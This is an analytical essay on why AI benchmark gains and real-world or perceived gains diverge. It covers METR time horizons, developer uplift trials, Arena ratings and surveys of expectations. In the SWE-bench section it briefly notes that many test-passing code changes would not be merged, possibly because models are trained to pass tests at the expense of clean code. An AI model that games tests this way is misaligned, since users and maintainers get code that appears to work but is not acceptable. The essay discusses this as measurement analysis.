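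Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. Naam uses little or no of the company's data because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and criticises Anthropic for this. Anthropic's agents may well do better on Anthropic's work than OpenAI's agents do on OpenAI's. But the two companies' best models have similar ECI scores, so if Anthropic had a very large lead in actual work, the index would have missed it, which would support Naam's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to such work.

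The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to the 33-fold ratio. Researchers sometimes delegate work that nobody could complete, perhaps because the idea is wrong or the data does not exist, whereas a person has finished most of METR's tasks. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve as shallow as the one for OpenAI in October, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about eight, and the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

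The two kinds of horizon may also measure hours differently, because METR's human times come from people new to the problem. If a researcher who knows OpenAI's systems works three times as fast, a six-hour task on METR's scale is a two-hour task on OpenAI's. If 15% of tasks are also impossible, the two effects together would account for a factor of about 24 out of Naam's 33. Both the threefold speed and the 15% are guesses, and the mistakes Epoch AI found show that models have real weaknesses in messy work. Even so, the ratio does not mean that benchmarks overstate models' ability 33 times over.

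Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The March and October figures support this, but the contrast is much weaker at 50%, where the benchmark horizon grew 3.9-fold and the internal one 2.6-fold, so the ratio between them widened by about half in seven months. Impossible tasks can't easily explain the slower internal growth. If their share stays the same and the curve keeps its shape, they shrink every internal horizon by the same factor and don't change the doubling time.

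### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench relies on automated tests, but the maintainers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts also care about whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and solves the problem sensibly. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project.

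Counting only the passing changes that maintainers would accept lowers the score, but it alters the percentage growth only if the share they accept is changing. Suppose they would accept half of the changes that pass. When the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 80.9% during 2025, the share of problems with an acceptable solution would have risen from 27.5% to about 40.5%. That is a gain of 13 points instead of 26, but both figures grew by 47%. The share with an acceptable solution would have grown faster than the benchmark score if newer models also write cleaner code, and more slowly if developers trained their models to pass tests at the expense of clean code.

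### Trials with developers

METR has also run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI in a trial from February to June 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A second trial began that August and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

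For the ten returning developers, tasks went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to taking 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. If the two estimates are independent, the change is a little more than two standard errors, so it is probably not just luck. But the comparison is imperfect because the ten who returned may differ from the rest of the original group. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who took part.

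METR believes that the second trial understates the benefit of AI, because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. If AI saves 80% of the time on three of ten equally long tasks and 10% on the other seven, the average saving is 31%, but if developers hold back the first three, the trial would measure only 10%. As models improve, developers will probably hold back more tasks, so a trial like this can show little change while AI becomes much more useful.

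METR has looked for other methods, and one of its researchers analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using the coding agent Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time it saved them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a method in which nobody has to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

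This measures the slope more directly than the earlier trials did, because it compares two models under the same conditions. But it covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure. The speed-up can also make a small difference in results look large. If people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time by 60% after 4.4 hours and by 62% after eight, people with Fable 5 would need to be only two percentage points ahead at 4.4 hours to count as 1.8 times as fast. To find out how much newer models speed up research in general, METR would need to test several kinds of task, preferably including some without a numerical result.

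### More code and more research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates what this implies for research, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis. If coding originally took a share *β* of a researcher's time, code output has risen by a factor *M*, and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's simplest model gives

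researcher output = *M*^*β*.

With *β* at one half, eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much research per person. Kwa also tries a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

The true figure could be lower, because AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code were 1.83 times as long, Kwa's estimate would fall to about 2. Researchers also use AI to make tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as web pages for viewing long-running experiments, and some of these contribute very little to the research.

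Kwa's figures are more informative about the rate of growth. Code output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If AI's code was equally wordy throughout, useful output rose by the same factor as total output, 3.2-fold in half a year. Kwa thinks wordiness contributed little to this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start. In the simplest model, a 3.2-fold rise in code means 1.8 times as much research per person. This would be an overestimate if a larger share of the newer code was barely useful.

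Even this is not the same as faster AI progress. Like Cotra, Kwa assumes that progress also depends on computing power, and makes the pace of research proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times as much research per person makes progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling code output again, to 16 times its old level, would raise the pace of progress to 2.1 times the original. The pace would grow by only 21% while code output grew by 100%, so the gap between them would widen.

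### Why the gap can widen and then close

Benchmark gains also differ from gains in actual work when the work has many steps. A benchmark of short tasks mostly measures success on single steps. If a job has ten independent steps and all of them must succeed, a model with success rate *p* on each step completes the job with probability *p*¹⁰. Long rubrics are hard to satisfy in full for the same reason.

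| Success on one step | Success on the whole job | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 points |
| 80% | 11% | 69 points |
| 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 99% | 90% | 9 points |

As the model's success rate on single steps rises from 50% to 80%, its score on a benchmark of short tasks improves rapidly, but it still fails almost every whole job. From 95% to 99%, the benchmark score gains only four points, but success on the whole job rises by 30 points. A company that tested a model on its own work during the first stage would conclude that benchmarks exaggerate progress, and one that did so during the last stage would conclude that they understate it. Real steps are not independent, and agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the point at which success on whole jobs starts to rise quickly will differ between kinds of work.

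## Why measured gains and perceived novelty come apart

A model has the same capabilities whoever uses it, but how new it seems also depends on what the user has seen before, what they ask it to do and what they expected. Two people can try the same model on the same day and disagree about the pace of progress, even though each accurately describes what they saw.

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for the news site Axios, describes two imaginary people who see AI differently. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and for writing emails or presentations, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches models improve all day and is often spooked by what they do. Their habits alone could produce this disagreement.

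### Easy requests, expert tasks and free versions

Older models already answered most everyday requests well, which leaves little room for a better model to impress. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last one at easy requests and three times as good at hard ones:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 97% | 98% |
| Success on hard requests | 20% | 60% |
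| Overall, for a user with 10% hard requests | 89% | 94% |
| Overall, for a user with 80% hard requests | 35% | 68% |

If the first user makes ten requests a week, the new model gives them about one extra good answer every two weeks, which they could easily miss. The second user's success rate nearly doubles.

Many of the largest recent gains are in work that few people do, such as research mathematics, so most users never see them. Obsolete calls such progress "illegible" and adds that the news does not always inform people of it. Most big news sites did not mention OpenAI's o3 when the company announced it in December 2024, and the next day four major outlets carried headlines suggesting that progress was slowing.

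Many workers also don't use AI for tasks where their colleagues do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey of US workers and describes AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers have adopted it. This supports the explanation only indirectly, since the finding concerns who uses AI and not how hard their requests are.

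People may also judge AI by a weaker version than the one that set the record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used reasoning models on a given day before GPT-5, and that 7% did now. Most free users had therefore seen little of the method behind most of the previous year's progress. A model's name is also an unreliable guide to how well it performs, since GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort ranked below the older GPT-4.1.

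### Frequent releases and rising expectations

If the frontier rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that gain can come as one jump of 15 points or as six steps of 2.5. On a benchmark with a shallow slope like WeirdML's, a jump of 15 points would take a model from 50% to 77%, while a step of 2.5 points would take it to only 55%. When the gain comes in six steps, someone who tries every version sees only small changes, but someone who returns after a year still sees a large one.

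Releases have become much more frequent. By Obsolete's count, almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only about three and a half months between the announcements of o3 and its predecessor. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records 14 models joining the site's rankings in four days that October. Not all of them were new, but few people could have kept track of what each one added.

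Expectations can rise faster than capability. OpenAI promised "a new generation of intelligence" in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement. If companies describe every release this way, users will expect a leap each time, even as more frequent releases make each step smaller. GPT-5 disappointed many people partly because they compared it with what companies had promised.

### Blind votes as a measure in between

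Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The votes are something between a benchmark score and a user's everyday impression of a model. Users choose the prompts and judge the answers themselves, but they don't know which model is new or famous, so a model's reputation can't sway them directly.

Arena converts the votes into Elo ratings, the scale that GDPval-AA also uses. The formula for the win probability follows from a simple assumption. Suppose each model has a strength *s*, and model A beats model B with probability

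*s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

The odds that A wins are then *s*_A to *s*_B. Odds of this kind multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, A beats C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a rating is defined as 400 × log₁₀ *s*, plus a constant that sets the zero point. For a rating difference *d* between A and B,

*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s*_A / *s*_B),

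so the odds are 10^(*d*/400) to 1. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

P(A wins) = 10^(*d*/400) / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When *d* is 25, the odds are 10^0.0625, or about 1.155 to 1. The probability of winning is 1.155/2.155, or about 54 wins in 100. A single user would need nearly 800 blind comparisons before a lead that small exceeded two standard errors, so users are unlikely to notice it in everyday use.

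In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had vote-based ratings of 1503, 1495, 1494 and 1481. That is a spread of 22 points, down from about 97 for the top four a year earlier. The index takes this convergence as a sign that capability no longer clearly separates the leading companies, but the votes cannot establish that. If one model always beat its rival on 7% of prompts and won half the time on the rest, it would win only about 54 times in 100, so their ratings would be close. But if those 7% were the hardest prompts, it could be far more capable than its rival.

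The votes and other measures do sometimes differ in this way. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a news roundup from June, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only four Arena points behind Claude Fable 5, which means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 51 times in 100. But on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Fable 5 scored 80.3%, so GPT-5.5 failed about twice as often. Anthropic reported those scores itself, but human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also passed 2.5 times as many freelance projects from Fable 5 as from GPT-5.5.

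Arena has rated Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 even closer together, at 1506 and 1505. Yet in METR's one-task pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Two models can therefore get almost the same rating from chat users and still differ greatly in how much they speed up a hard technical task.

Votes have other weaknesses as measures of capability. Stanford HAI notes that people may prefer an answer for its length, its style or its position on the page, whether or not it is correct. Companies can also improve a model's rating by training it on the kind of data that Arena collects.

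The highest ratings over time show how these votes can mislead about pace:

| Date | Top model | Rating | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1322 | – |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1405 | 47 points a year |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 90 points a year |
| After June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1506 | 3 points in all |

Like the ECI, the ratings rose faster once reasoning models arrived, although two ratings per period are too few to measure the change well. The ratings then almost stopped rising, while the best ECI score rose from a little over 157 in March 2026 to 162.5 in June. The most likely reason is that voters' prompts had become too easy to separate the best models, so votes can saturate even though the rating scale has no maximum.

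Three years of progress look modest on this scale. Opus 4.6 scores 181 points higher than GPT-4, which means voters would prefer it about 74 times in 100. Over the same period, the time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

People who are unimpressed by AI don't seem to be simply unaware of what it can do. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026), including when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

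They differed widely about the future:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI will be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

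The answers about people's own work are hard to compare, because Anthropic employs many programmers and AI is unusually good at programming. The Nobel question doesn't have this problem, since everyone judged the same task. The answers to it show that people can agree about how capable AI is and still disagree about how fast it will improve.

Differences between the surveys cannot explain a gap of 52 percentage points. The public sample had 10,980 people from an online panel that anyone could join, weighted to match the US population, while the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Even if 21% had chosen "don't know" on the Nobel question and all of them expected such a discovery by 2030, counting them would raise the public figure only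 from 39% to about 52%.

Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in people's experience of AI's capabilities. Staff see more of the trend because the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public does. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and its staff have a financial interest in its success. A similar gap exists outside Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, found that the public's predictions differed widely from experts'.

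Another Anthropic survey from 2026 covered people who use its products. The Decoder reported the main result under the title *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. These users say AI can already do a larger share of their work than the average US worker expects it to be able to do in 2030. Using Claude may have raised their opinion of AI, or people whose work suits AI may be more likely to use Claude. Anthropic called users' expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" regardless of experience, which suggests that more use does not by itself lead people to expect faster progress.

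News can change people's expectations of AI even when they have no new experience of it. When Sacher and colleagues repeated the public survey in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, more than sampling error usually produces in samples of this size. Two weeks earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI that drew 142 million views. It is unclear from the survey whether the warning caused the rise.

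People can also find a product underwhelming without thinking that AI is developing slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" in an October poll. That answer depends on both how fast people think AI is developing and how fast they want it to develop, so it isn't an estimate of pace either.

### ChatGPT and the opposite case

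A product can also seem revolutionary when measured capability has barely changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Developers could already pay to use closely related models, but few people outside the field had tried them. Most new users compared ChatGPT with the search engines and chatbots they knew, so the improvement seemed enormous to them.

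The best ECI score rose by only 0.3 points in the 12 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, making that one of the slowest years on the index. Millions more people tried a chatbot for the first time during the same period, and public excitement made AI progress seem unusually fast.

People who saw ChatGPT as new were still responding to real improvements. OpenAI had trained the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, and anyone could use it without writing code. These improvements, which multiple-choice tests of knowledge hardly measured, made the model useful to far more people.

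### When the unimpressed user is right

A user who sees no improvement may have found a weakness that benchmarks miss, such as inconsistency. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes research in which models attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Newer models were much more accurate, but the consistency of their results improved more slowly, and the steps they took and the cost of each attempt varied about as much as with older models.

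Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose one model always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks, and another has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. Both score 80%, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first model, while everything the second one does has to be checked. If an update raised the second model's score to 85%, the user would still have to check everything, so the update might save very little time.

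Failures on simple tasks matter even when few users need AI for the task, because they make it harder to predict what else a model will get wrong. Stanford HAI reports that the best model on ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Such a complaint can become another measure of progress once someone turns it into a test. SimpleBench asks common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high school students score about 75%. The reasoning model o1 scored about half that, but by March 2026 the best models had roughly caught up with people.

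### Telling the two explanations apart

When scores rise and users are unimpressed, either the users are not in a position to see a real gain, or the gain has not made the model more useful. Everyday requests can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict that the new model will seem about the same. The following checks can:

| Check | If users can't see a real gain | If the gain isn't useful |
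|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison on hard tasks from the user's own work | The new model wins clearly | The models remain about equal |
| Switching from a free version to the strongest one | The user finds it more useful | Little changes |
| Asking people who skipped a year of releases | They notice a large improvement | They notice little |
| Measuring the time taken to finish acceptable work | It falls for people with hard tasks | It stays about the same |

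The first check needs only a few tasks if the difference is large. If two models were equally good, the new one would win 10 or more of 12 blind comparisons only about 2% of the time. The user should set a standard for acceptable work beforehand, so that an answer doesn't win just because it looks better.

If a comparison uses only tasks that the old model has already failed, both models have to attempt them afresh, because an inconsistent model will succeed on some of its past failures by luck. If the old model succeeds on each task 40% of the time, it still has a 40% chance of succeeding right after a failure. A new model with the same ability would therefore appear to solve 40% of the tasks that its predecessor "couldn't do".
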